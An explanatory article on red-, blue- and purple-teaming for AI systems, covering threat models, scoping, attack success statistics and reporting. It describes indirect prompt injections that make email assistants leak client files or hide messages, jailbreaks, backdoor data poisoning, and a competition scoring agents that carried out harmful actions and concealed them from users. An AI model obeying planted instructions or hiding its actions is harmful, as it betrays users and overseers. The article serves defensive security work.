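# Red teaming and blue teaming in securing AI systems

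## What red teams and blue teams do, and what changes when the target is an AI system

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Blue teaming means defending the system by building its protections, watching for attacks and repairing what breaks. Both practices come from the military and computer security, and both are now applied to AI systems, which here means language models, such as those behind chatbots, and the products that companies build around them. In a bank's computer network, it is usually clear who attacks and who defends. With an AI model, red teams get most of the attention, and it is often hard to say who the defenders are.

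### The roles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. The team aims to demonstrate both the damage a successful attack would do and "what works for the defenders". People tend to forget the second aim. Even if a red team gets in everywhere, it leaves out much of what the organisation needs to know if it can't say which alarms went off.

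NIST defines *blue team* in two ways. In one, the blue team defends an organisation against mock attackers over a significant period, under rules that a neutral referee monitors. In the other, it is a group of independent reviewers who examine a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before a red team tests it. For AI systems, it is more useful to define the blue team more broadly, as everyone who builds, monitors and repairs the defences. At an AI developer, that includes the engineers who train the model to refuse certain requests.

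Somebody also has to keep the exercise from doing real damage. NIST's *White Team* entry covers both the referee and a small group who know about an unannounced attack in advance and keep it within agreed bounds. This control group authorises the exercise and can stop it. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a set of rules for testing the live systems of banks and other financial firms, gives the job to a "control team" and keeps the test secret from the blue team. Defenders who know the date of an attack will be watching for it, and the test then measures very little about how they perform on a normal day.

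In purple teaming, red and blue teams work together so that each attack is immediately used to improve a defence. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) describes formats ranging from a tabletop discussion to a technical test, and treats purple teaming as a supplement to the secret phase of a test, not a replacement for it. Purple teaming is a way for two groups to work together, not a single team, though interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) show that in some organisations the same people do both jobs.

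### Where the colours come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. The terms took hold in the United States during the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) was using red teams to probe classified computer systems. In its best-known exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, an NSA red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces. The National Security Archive, which has posted declassified records of the exercise, credits it with leading directly to what became US Cyber Command. Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016) reports that the red team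 belonged to the defensive side of the agency. Technicians had already been detecting break-ins to military networks, but few senior officers cared, and the mock attack was a way to get them to listen to the defenders.

AI developers took the term "red team" from computer security but mostly did not adopt "blue team". At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate new text). For instance, they tried to get a model to insist on a wrong answer to a maths problem. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, a commentary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports that some experts think such prompting resembles stress testing more than a simulated break-in. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) also found that significant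 questions remain open about what the term means and what role the practice can play in regulation.

The term "purple" entered AI security in December 2023, when Meta launched a project called Purple Llama. VentureBeat reported that Meta took the name from purple teaming to signal a combination of attack and defence. Meta released mostly software: CyberSecEval, which tests a model's cybersecurity risks, and Llama Guard, which screens a model's inputs and outputs. Both are useful to a purple team, but neither involves an attacker and a defender working together, which is what the term had meant in network security.

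### Tests that go by similar names

Companies use "red teaming" to mean several quite different kinds of test. It helps to compare them by who attacks, whether anyone defends, and what the system's owner has at the end.

| | Who attacks | Does anyone defend? | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team exercise | People or programs imitating a particular adversary, free to choose their route within the agreed scope | In a network exercise, yes, and usually without warning | An account of how far the attack got, what the defenders noticed and what needs repair |
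| Penetration test | Testers looking for technical faults, often in one system | Staff usually know of the test, and their reaction is not its subject | A list of vulnerabilities |
| Benchmark | Nobody in person; a program runs a fixed set of cases | No | A score that allows comparison between systems |
| Audit | Nobody; an examiner compares evidence with stated requirements | No | A judgement on whether the system meets them |

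The European Central Bank is most concerned with the difference between the first two rows, penetration tests and red team exercises. A penetration test gives a detailed view of technical faults but doesn't follow a targeted attack through the whole organisation, including its people and procedures, as a red team exercise does. The bank's framework doesn't allow a red team exercise to be graded as a simple pass or fail.

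By this standard, a lot of AI red teaming belongs lower in the table. Spending a week trying to prompt a model into breaking its rules is close to a penetration test of one component. If someone runs last year's hostile prompts against this year's model, that is a benchmark, and the model can do well on it because its developer trained it on those prompts.

### The layers of an AI product

Suppose a public library offers an assistant that answers questions about books, reads messages sent to the library and renews loans. The assistant is built around a language model that the library rents from a developer. The developer's engineers defend the model by training it to refuse some requests, but the library can't retrain it.

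Filters are separate programs, such as Llama Guard, that check requests to the model and its answers. The filter's operator, either the developer or the firm that assembled the product, can adjust it without changing the model. Tools and permissions determine what the assistant can do. For example, it might be able to renew a loan but not delete a reader's account. An assistant that can take such actions on its own is an AI agent, and the product team that grants its permissions is part of the blue team, even if no one has told them. The whole system runs on ordinary software and infrastructure (the website, the database of readers, the servers), which conventional security staff defend.

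An attacker can cross all of these layers in one attempt, while the defenders may work for three different employers. If the library's security officer receives a report about the model's behaviour, the officer can tighten a permission or ask for a stricter filter, but otherwise has to wait for the developer.

Two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. For example, the library might forbid its assistant to reveal the endings of detective novels, but a reader gets one by asking for a quiz on the last chapter. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in data that the agent reads. For example, a publisher sends the library a message with a line telling the assistant to recommend the publisher's gardening book to everybody. When a librarian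 asks for a summary of the day's post, the assistant reads the line and follows the instruction.

Data poisoning happens before the product exists. Someone tampers with the material a model learns from, for example by planting reviews online so that the model praises one dull novel whenever a certain rare word appears in a question. CSET calls this kind of manipulation, in which a trigger sets off the behaviour, a backdoor. The librarian can do very little about it and may never come across the trigger word.

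Testers usually report two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. If testers send the library 200 messages with planted instructions and the assistant obeys 30 of them, the ASR is 15%. Benign utility is the share of ordinary, unattacked tasks that the system still completes, such as 92 out of 100. Customers need both numbers from a vendor because a defense can lower the ASR by disabling useful functions. If the library stops its assistant from reading messages at all, the ASR for this attack drops to zero, but if 40 of those 100 ordinary tasks require reading messages, benign utility can't be higher than 60%.

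### Is AI red teaming a branch of cyber red teaming?

An organisation with a red team for its network has to decide whether that team should also test its chatbot. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, think it should, with help. Several of them work at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They describe AI red teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. In their view, security testers now have to learn about AI models, just as they had to learn about cloud services and internet-connected devices when those appeared.

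They argue that imitating an adversary is what makes a team a red team. An attacker who wants the library's reader records doesn't care whether the way in is a cleverly worded message to the model or an unprotected database, so a team that tests only one of the two isn't imitating that attacker.

Sinha and colleagues argue that cyber red teams and AI testers each have what the other lacks. Cyber red teams work under written rules of engagement, with an explicit description of the attacker and the attacker's resources. They have mature tools and an established procedure, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for telling everyone a flaw affects. AI testers often have none of this. Sinha and colleagues mention a method for extracting training data from models, which researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. AI testers,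 however, know how models fail, often in ways nobody predicted and for reasons nobody can find by reading the model's internals, which, unlike source code, aren't written for people to read.

The evidence for the split comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of an engagement, such as agreeing terms with the owner or scanning for ways in. The review is good evidence that the two literatures are separate, but weaker evidence about working teams, because it counts only what people publish. An academic who jailbreaks a public chatbot has no host to agree terms with, and a company team that tests the model and network together may never write a paper about it.

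### Flaws that no patch removes

The paper's most important claim for a blue team is that AI systems often contain bugs that nobody can patch. Two faults in the library's product show how these differ from ordinary bugs. In the first, the website shows a reader's loans to anyone who changes a number in the page's address. A programmer finds the code that should check who is asking, adds the check, and writes a test that tries the same trick again. After the fix, changing the number never reveals another reader's loans.

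The other fault is the model's habit of giving away endings in the form of a quiz. Engineers can't fix this by correcting a line of code, because the habit lies in billions of numerical weights that also produce everything else the model does. They can train the model on examples of refusing such requests, which makes the behaviour rarer, most reliably for requests that resemble the examples. They usually can't show that it has gone. Sinha and colleagues point to adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that a classifier misreads. Researchers have studied these for over a decade and made little progress on robustness.

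If each attempt at an attack works with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. Training that cuts *p* to 0.1% raises that number to 693, which is a real obstacle for a casual user typing prompts by hand but a small one for an attacker using a script. In practice, attempts aren't independent. Once somebody finds a phrasing that works, others can copy it, but a defender who monitors accounts can also notice sixty failed attempts from one of them and close it.

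Some flaws in conventional systems can't be fully patched either, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that engineers regard as unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Security engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making new ones harder to develop and putting further defences behind the weak point. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI models. They also suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific implementation of it as a separate vulnerability. The main difference is that such weaknesses are closer to the norm in trained models, whereas they are exceptions in conventional software.

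Engineers can't patch the model, but they may still be able to patch the product built on it. If the library's assistant has no permission to send email, no hidden instruction can make it send any, and engineers can patch permissions like any other ordinary code. More generally, according to the paper, engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put proper controls around them. These controls don't help when the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because outsiders can then run it without them. Permissions also don't help when the harm is the text that the model writes.

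### What network security has no word for

That last case is the hardest one for the paper's thesis. When a user with a valid account gets a chatbot to write hate speech, nobody has broken in, no data has leaked, and the person harmed is probably neither the user nor the company. Misuse is similar, since a paying customer might use a model to help attack somebody else's computers. Network security mostly protects an organisation from intruders, so it has no obvious counterpart to either problem.

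Sinha and colleagues state the opposing view more broadly, as the claim that software and AI systems differ in kind. People who hold it want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) for AI, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The reply is that the systems may differ in kind but still have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, since adversaries take the path of least resistance through any system.

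This seems right about prompt injection, where the damage is done through tools and permissions, but it mostly misses the point about hate speech. The paper concedes that such harms are beyond the scope of typical cybersecurity, and asks cyber teams to consult psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists as needed. A critic could fairly answer that cybersecurity doesn't look much like the parent discipline if it has to get both its idea of harm and its experts from other fields.

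The habit of asking about the attacker carries over to AI systems. Critics have faulted jailbreak research for not considering whether a person could have found the same content with a web search, a question any competent cyber team would ask at the start. The test of success carries over less well, because an intruder either has the file or doesn't, but somebody has to decide what counts as "breaking" a model. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop of researchers, officials and companies, lists this among the unsettled questions of definition.

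Majumdar and colleagues object for a different reason. In their view, cybersecurity had already narrowed red teaming to an adversarial exercise, when its original purpose was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, including whether to build the system at all. Merging two narrow practices wouldn't restore that purpose. They agree that red teams should work more closely with defenders, and ask for a dedicated blue team that works alongside the red team from development until the system is retired.

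### An attack with nobody on watch

Such a blue team would be a considerable change, because much of what people call AI red teaming has no live defender. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes an organised search for an AI system's weaknesses, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers helping the testers. The definition includes no one trying to stop the testers, and it omits the general entry's aim of demonstrating what works for the defenders. The DEF CON players of 2023 also faced safeguards that developers had built beforehand, with no team defending the systems during play.

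An exercise of this kind can show that an attack on a model succeeds on the sixty-ninth attempt, but not whether anyone would have noticed the first sixty-eight. CSET writes that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it", which is also true for networks. But a network's defenders get some practice during the attack, and afterwards they can compare what they saw with what the attackers did. When testers probe a model in isolation, the engineers who must repair it have no such record. The blue team's work begins when the report arrives, and by then the testers may well have moved on to another model.

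## How the scope of an exercise decides what it finds

Before a red team starts work, someone has to set the scope of the exercise, which covers what the team may attack, which attacker it will imitate, what access, time and tools it will have, and what will count as success. The *threat model* is the part of the scope that describes the attacker's goal, access and resources.

Changing one number in a threat model can turn a good result into a bad one, as *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) shows. In distillation, someone trains a cheap "student" model on the answers of an expensive one, and a defence against this makes those answers less useful for training. When the simulated attacker could ask only as many questions as there were prompts in its collection, the defence cut the student's accuracy by as much as 40%. When the attacker could go through the same prompts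 repeatedly, the loss could shrink to a few percent. A developer who ran only the first test would think the defence worked.

Suppose an accountancy firm gives its staff an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads incoming messages, searches the firm's files and sends replies.

### The attacker and the goal

Microsoft's AI red team describes every attack under the same few headings. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations that the team had carried out by October 2024. Their threat model ontology, a standard vocabulary for attacks, has five parts:

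- The *system* is the model or application under test.
- The *actor* is the person the team imitates.
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe how the attack proceeds, from its broad stages down to the exact steps.
- The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- The *impact* is the harm that follows.

One example is an indirect prompt injection against an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer who wants the user to click a malicious link. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing instructions from data, and the impact depends on whether the link steals data or installs malicious software.

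The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In one operation, Microsoft's testers played chatbot users in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and recorded who appeared in the images. An exercise limited to scammers would have missed both problems. At the accountancy firm, a hurried employee might ask for "the Miller file" and send a client the wrong Miller's tax return. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it.

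The attacker's skill also affects what an exercise finds. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), language models acted as attackers, writing test inputs meant to expose insecure behaviour in programming tasks. The strongest attacker, GPT-5.4, succeeded on about 20% of tasks when asked for one test input and about 40% when asked for 10 to 20. Weaker attackers levelled off earlier, so giving them more attempts didn't make up for the difference. Surviving a weak attacker is therefore poor evidence of how the firm's assistant would do against a strong one.

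### The part of the system under test

The same model can look secure in one setting and vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reported on prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

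What a team finds also depends on whether it tests the model alone or the product around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), a report on the model's testing, gives results for attacks on models that use a web browser. Professional red teamers wrote the attacks, and each of 129 test environments allowed ten attempts. Without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded against either model when Anthropic turned on two safeguards together, one that looks for planted instructions in incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions.

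So a team that tested only the models would report that one was about thirty times as vulnerable as the other, which the engineers who train them need to know. A team that tested the product would find no difference. The accountancy firm mostly needs this second result because it can only buy the product, though the zero applies only to those attacks in those environments.

Sometimes the weakness has nothing to do with the model. In one of Microsoft's cases, the team tested an application that used generative AI to process video and found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could upload a specially made file and make the server send requests to internal resources that outsiders couldn't reach. Testers who only wrote prompts would have missed this flaw. The engineers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with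 no network access.

A scope also has to list what the team must leave alone, which matters most when a test could reach real outside systems.

### Access

Testers with the least access use the public interface, as a customer would. They find out whether the product's defences hold, but if the model refuses everything they ask, they don't learn what it could have done.

To learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed, a developer can give red teamers a version with those safeguards reduced. Anthropic did this when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a social media campaign to discourage people from voting for a candidate. The fully trained model refused. A "helpful-only" version, which had received less training to avoid harm, scored a median of 23.5 out of 32 for carrying out the campaign on simulated platforms. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial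 human direction. A blue team can use both results to decide how much protection the refusals need, because it knows roughly what would happen if they failed.

Attackers may also be able to bypass the chat window. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists two ways. An attacker might use a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further, to weaken its safeguards with harmful examples. Or the attacker might steal the model's weights and run it without any guardrails. If theft is a real possibility, a test confined to the public interface will make the developer's filters seem more effective than they are.

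Giving testers more access to a model doesn't always make a test more realistic. Testers who have the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to construct attacks. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work just as well, and most commercial systems don't give outsiders the access that gradients require. The researchers advise teams to try simple methods first because real attackers are likely to do so.

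Access also includes what the attacker knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could read the whole conversation that led up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A stranger writing to the accountancy firm would know neither. The paper therefore treats its success rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast of what will happen to real users.

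### Time and the number of attempts

A team's chance of breaking in depends heavily on how many attempts its budget allows. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, when *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 independent attempts, 63% after 100 and 92% after 250.

Measured success rates are often well below what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. Anthropic's system card has several examples, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model. The table compares the measured and predicted rates.

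| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompt injection | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompt injection | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) | Anthropic |
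| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) | Anthropic |

The main reason is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of the tasks the accountancy firm gives its assistant are immune to an attack, and the attack works 2% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attack will have succeeded on about 87% of the vulnerable tasks, which is 43% of all tasks, instead of the 63% expected if every task had a 1% success rate. After 250 attempts the figure is just under 50%, and it can't exceed 50%.

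The last two rows of the table have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while the roughly 15 in computer use all came from one. A blue team would look for a general weakness in the first case and start with that single scenario in the second.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. It uses 100 attempts at each harmful request to estimate how the chance of success varies across requests, then calculates the success rate for 1,000 attempts. In its model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α). The exponent α depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success, and a small α means that the success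 rate rises slowly with extra attempts. The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

The attack that works better on one attempt isn't always the one that works better over several. In one test against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. If a red team allows only one attempt per request, the blue team may start by defending against the method that is less effective over repeated attempts.

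Attackers also learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, one template, used 63 times with minimal changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against some models rose sharply around the time participants discovered templates like this. A success rate measured before such a discovery underestimates the later rate.

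Each attempt also takes the attacker effort. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) argues that an ordinary success rate ignores this, and proposes measuring how soon the first success comes within a fixed number of strategies and conversational turns. For the accountancy firm, an attack that works on the third message is more urgent than one that needs three hundred, even if both count as successes in the final report.

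Short sessions also change what testers look for. Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly reported red team exercises. Testers recruited from the general public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. In two of the exercises, testing reportedly lasted six or seven months. Harms that take longer to produce may go untested in short sessions, and a reader of the results could wrongly conclude that the system doesn't produce them.

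### The test for success

A red team needs a rule for deciding whether an attack worked. In the competition, an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer hid the action in about 53% of those, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. The rate would have been nearly twice as high if the action alone had been enough.

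Both rules are defensible. If the assistant emails a client's tax file to a stranger, the stranger has the file whether or not the assistant tells the user. But a user who sees what happened can call the client and change the passwords, so a firm that wants to test its response has reason to count concealed attacks separately.

When testers make thousands of attempts, they usually use a program, called a judge, to decide which ones succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how the judge's mistakes can make two equally safe systems look different. On average, the measured success rate is the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false alarm rate times the true failure rate. Suppose half the attacks on each system really succeed. If the judge recognises 76% of the successes against one system and wrongly counts 16%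 of the failures as successes, the measured rate will be 46%. If it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30% for the other system, the measured rate will be 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

The prompts can also be poor tests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged that only one clearly would. A model that answers the other nine may score badly without doing anything its developer forbids.

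### Breadth, depth and working backwards

A team with limited time can't cover every attacker, component and harm. It can test many harms briefly, follow one attack path as far as it leads, or pick the worst outcome and work backwards through the ways an attacker might cause it.

A broad exercise gives defenders a rough map of where the product misbehaves, including places nobody had thought to protect. It can also supply cases for a benchmark that the blue team can run on every new version. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which measures kinds of harm that are already defined. Their red team looks for new kinds of harm and for risks that depend on how a particular product is used, and it leaves standard safety benchmarks to partner teams. For instance, the team connected a persuasive model to speech software to see whether it could run telephone scams,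 and built a working demonstration.

An exercise that follows one attack in depth shows how several small weaknesses combine. In one Microsoft operation, the team used prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions, then planted an instruction that made the application write a script calling them, and finally ran the script to extract private data. Each step might look minor in a list of separate findings. Defenders who see the whole chain can choose the easiest place to break it, but they learn little about anything outside it.

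Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working backwards from harmful outcomes, and choosing those outcomes by asking what the system can do and where people use it. A small model may not understand base64, a way of encoding text, so testing whether it obeys base64 instructions would probably waste time. The same model carries much more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories. Starting from the harm makes the findings more likely to matter to the system's owner, provided that the owner has picked the right harm.

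*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases the red team's scope on a safety case, the developer's detailed argument that its safeguards reduce a risk to an acceptable level. The red team identifies the assumptions that the argument depends on and looks for counterexamples. If it finds one, the blue team knows which part of the argument failed as well as which attack succeeded.

### One email assistant, three repair lists

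Suppose the accountancy firm can afford one exercise and is considering three scopes. In the broad one, testers act as employees and spend a week looking for a dozen kinds of harm. In the deep one, they spend the week on a single attack path, in which a hidden instruction in a stranger's email makes the assistant search the files and send one out. In the third, the partners name the outcome they fear most, a stranger obtaining a client's tax file, and the team looks for any route to it, whether or not the model is involved.

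| Scope | What the team finds | What the firm repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Many harms, briefly | The assistant matches a rude client's tone and insults him; it invents a filing deadline | Screen outgoing replies for abuse; make the assistant link every date to its source; report both faults to the model's developer |
| One attack path, in detail | The model sometimes obeys hidden text; it can search every client's folder while answering any message; it can send attachments to unknown addresses | Remove hidden text from incoming mail; limit each search to the relevant client; require an employee's approval for attachments to new addresses |
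| Backwards from a leaked tax file | An outdated attachment converter exposes other files; a log that the whole office can read keeps copies of everything the assistant opens; old sharing links need no password | Update and isolate the converter; restrict the log and delete old copies; close the links |

The product is the same in every row, but the lists have no findings in common. With only the first list, the firm might spend its budget making the assistant more polite and leave it able to search every client's files. With only the third, it would fix several leaks without checking whether the assistant gives clients correct dates. A different team working backwards might well have found the hidden-text attack too, but it may not look for a harder route to the files once it has found an easy one.

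All three could also miss an attack from the competition. In it, a fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then misses the deadline, and the firm could lose a client. The broad team would miss this attack because its testers play employees, and the other two would miss it because they are looking for files that leave the firm.

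### The case against vague scopes and narrow ones

Feffer and colleagues argue that much of AI red teaming has hardly any scope. In the six exercises they studied, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Organisers hoped broad aims would produce varied findings, but testers short of time often didn't produce them. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The exercises also had no common standard for reporting, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

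They also surveyed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that almost everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. From all this they conclude that presenting red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that mostly reassures the audience.

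The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They could study only what companies had disclosed, and a company may run careful tests in private. In every case they examined, red teaming also found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want organisers to state publicly which version of the model is under test, what level of risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, and who is responsible for the repairs.

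Majumdar and colleagues argue instead that red teams concentrate too much on the model. They want red teams to test both the model and the whole system, with system testing covering seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask the accountants whether they need an assistant that can send email without approval. At the last, it would ask who deletes the client data left in the backups. Prompting the model would not answer either question. They concede that this approach would take tools that do not yet exist and organisational changes, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is partly random.

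The usual defence of narrow scopes is that they produce results people can compare and act on. Chouldechova and colleagues give good reasons for the claim about comparison. They ask researchers to specify the test for success, the range of goals and the attacker's conditions before comparing any numbers. One study they criticise reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. But the new method got 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the older method got only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

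They then simply sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, which succeeded on 83% of the requests. Another study, using a slightly different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model. Much of the success that seemed to come from a skillful attack may have come from the number of tries.

Customers face the same difficulty with the developers' own reports. VentureBeat compared two from spring 2026 and found that OpenAI had tested one part of GPT-5.5's system against attacks it already knew and reported a robustness score (higher is better). Anthropic had reported attack success rates (lower is better) for several parts, so a buyer can learn almost nothing about which product is safer by comparing the figures.

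The claim about repairs is also correct, at least for ordinary software. Microsoft's engineers could act on the FFmpeg finding because it identified a component, a flaw and a consequence. They would not have known where to start with a report that the application "can be unsafe". A precise scope also lets the team repeat the same test after each repair, which Microsoft does in rounds it calls break-fix cycles.

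But a scope can be precise without being confined to the model. The leaked tax file is a very specific outcome, and the team examined the converter, the log and the sharing links while looking for it. Feffer and colleagues mostly ask for precision and Majumdar and colleagues for coverage, so an organisation could satisfy much of both by writing several precise scopes for different parts of a product. Running several exercises costs more than running one, and the scopes still leave out whatever nobody thought to include, which is a reason to keep some time for open-ended testing even though its results will be hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming because a single example can prove that a weakness exists, and the blue team can start work on it without knowing the success rate.

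## How findings are reported, ranked and assigned

A red team usually gives the defenders a written report of its findings. Someone then has to decide whether each finding is valid, how serious it is and who should fix it, which security staff call *triage*. Suppose a tester finds that a stranger can manipulate the accountancy firm's email assistant by sending the firm a message with hidden text. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's messages, the assistant obeys the hidden text and gives the wrong filing deadline for a client's tax return. The attack works in six of the tester's 20 attempts.

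### What a usable report contains

The engineer who receives the report will have to repeat the attack, work out which defence failed and judge what the failure could cost. For that, the report needs to cover:

- *Version and settings:* which model and product the tester used, which filters were on, and what the assistant could do without approval.
- *Steps or transcript:* the stranger's message, the employee's request and the assistant's full answer.
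- *Attempts and successes:* 20 and 6, with the rule for counting a success and the number of other messages the tester tried first.
- *The safeguard that failed:* the mail filter let the hidden text through, and the model's training didn't stop it from obeying.
- *The harm:* the client files late and pays a penalty.
- *Who could cause it:* anyone who can send the firm an email.

Many forms for reporting problems with AI systems leave out details that developers need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 forms that AI developers, security agencies and incident databases use to collect reports. The shortest, one of OpenAI's, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, had 53. Developers need to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since laws differ between countries. Most forms ask only for the model's name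 or leave the rest to a free-text box. If a report mentions only "Claude", Anthropic has to guess the version, the mode and whether the user was on Anthropic's website or in another company's product.

People who report to Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* include the conversation ID, which they get by typing a short command. The ID is more reliable for engineers than a reporter's memory of the settings. For an event on its workplace assistant in early 2026, Microsoft also asked reporters how they had expected the system to behave. Unlike a crash, an odd answer from a language model may not be an obvious fault, so this helps engineers see what the reporter thinks is wrong.

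Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, because that changes how fast they must act. Only two of the 12 forms include this question. Reports should omit some evidence, such as sexual images of children produced by a model, because possessing or submitting it may be a crime. Few of the forms include a warning about this.

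### Six successes in twenty attempts

A single transcript proves that the assistant can give the wrong deadline, but not how often it does. In ordinary software, the same input usually produces the same result, so one failure is strong evidence that the input will fail again. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same message may produce the error on one attempt and not on the next. A single successful attempt could therefore come from a weakness that appears nearly every time or from one that appears in 3% of attempts.

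More attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates, and a confidence interval shows by how much. With six successes in 20 attempts, the measured rate is 30%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. True rates outside that range are hard to reconcile with the result. At a true rate of 12%, the tester would get six or more successes only about 2.5% of the time, and at 54%, the tester would get six or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

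| Successes | Attempts | Measured rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 12% to 54% |
| 60 | 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |

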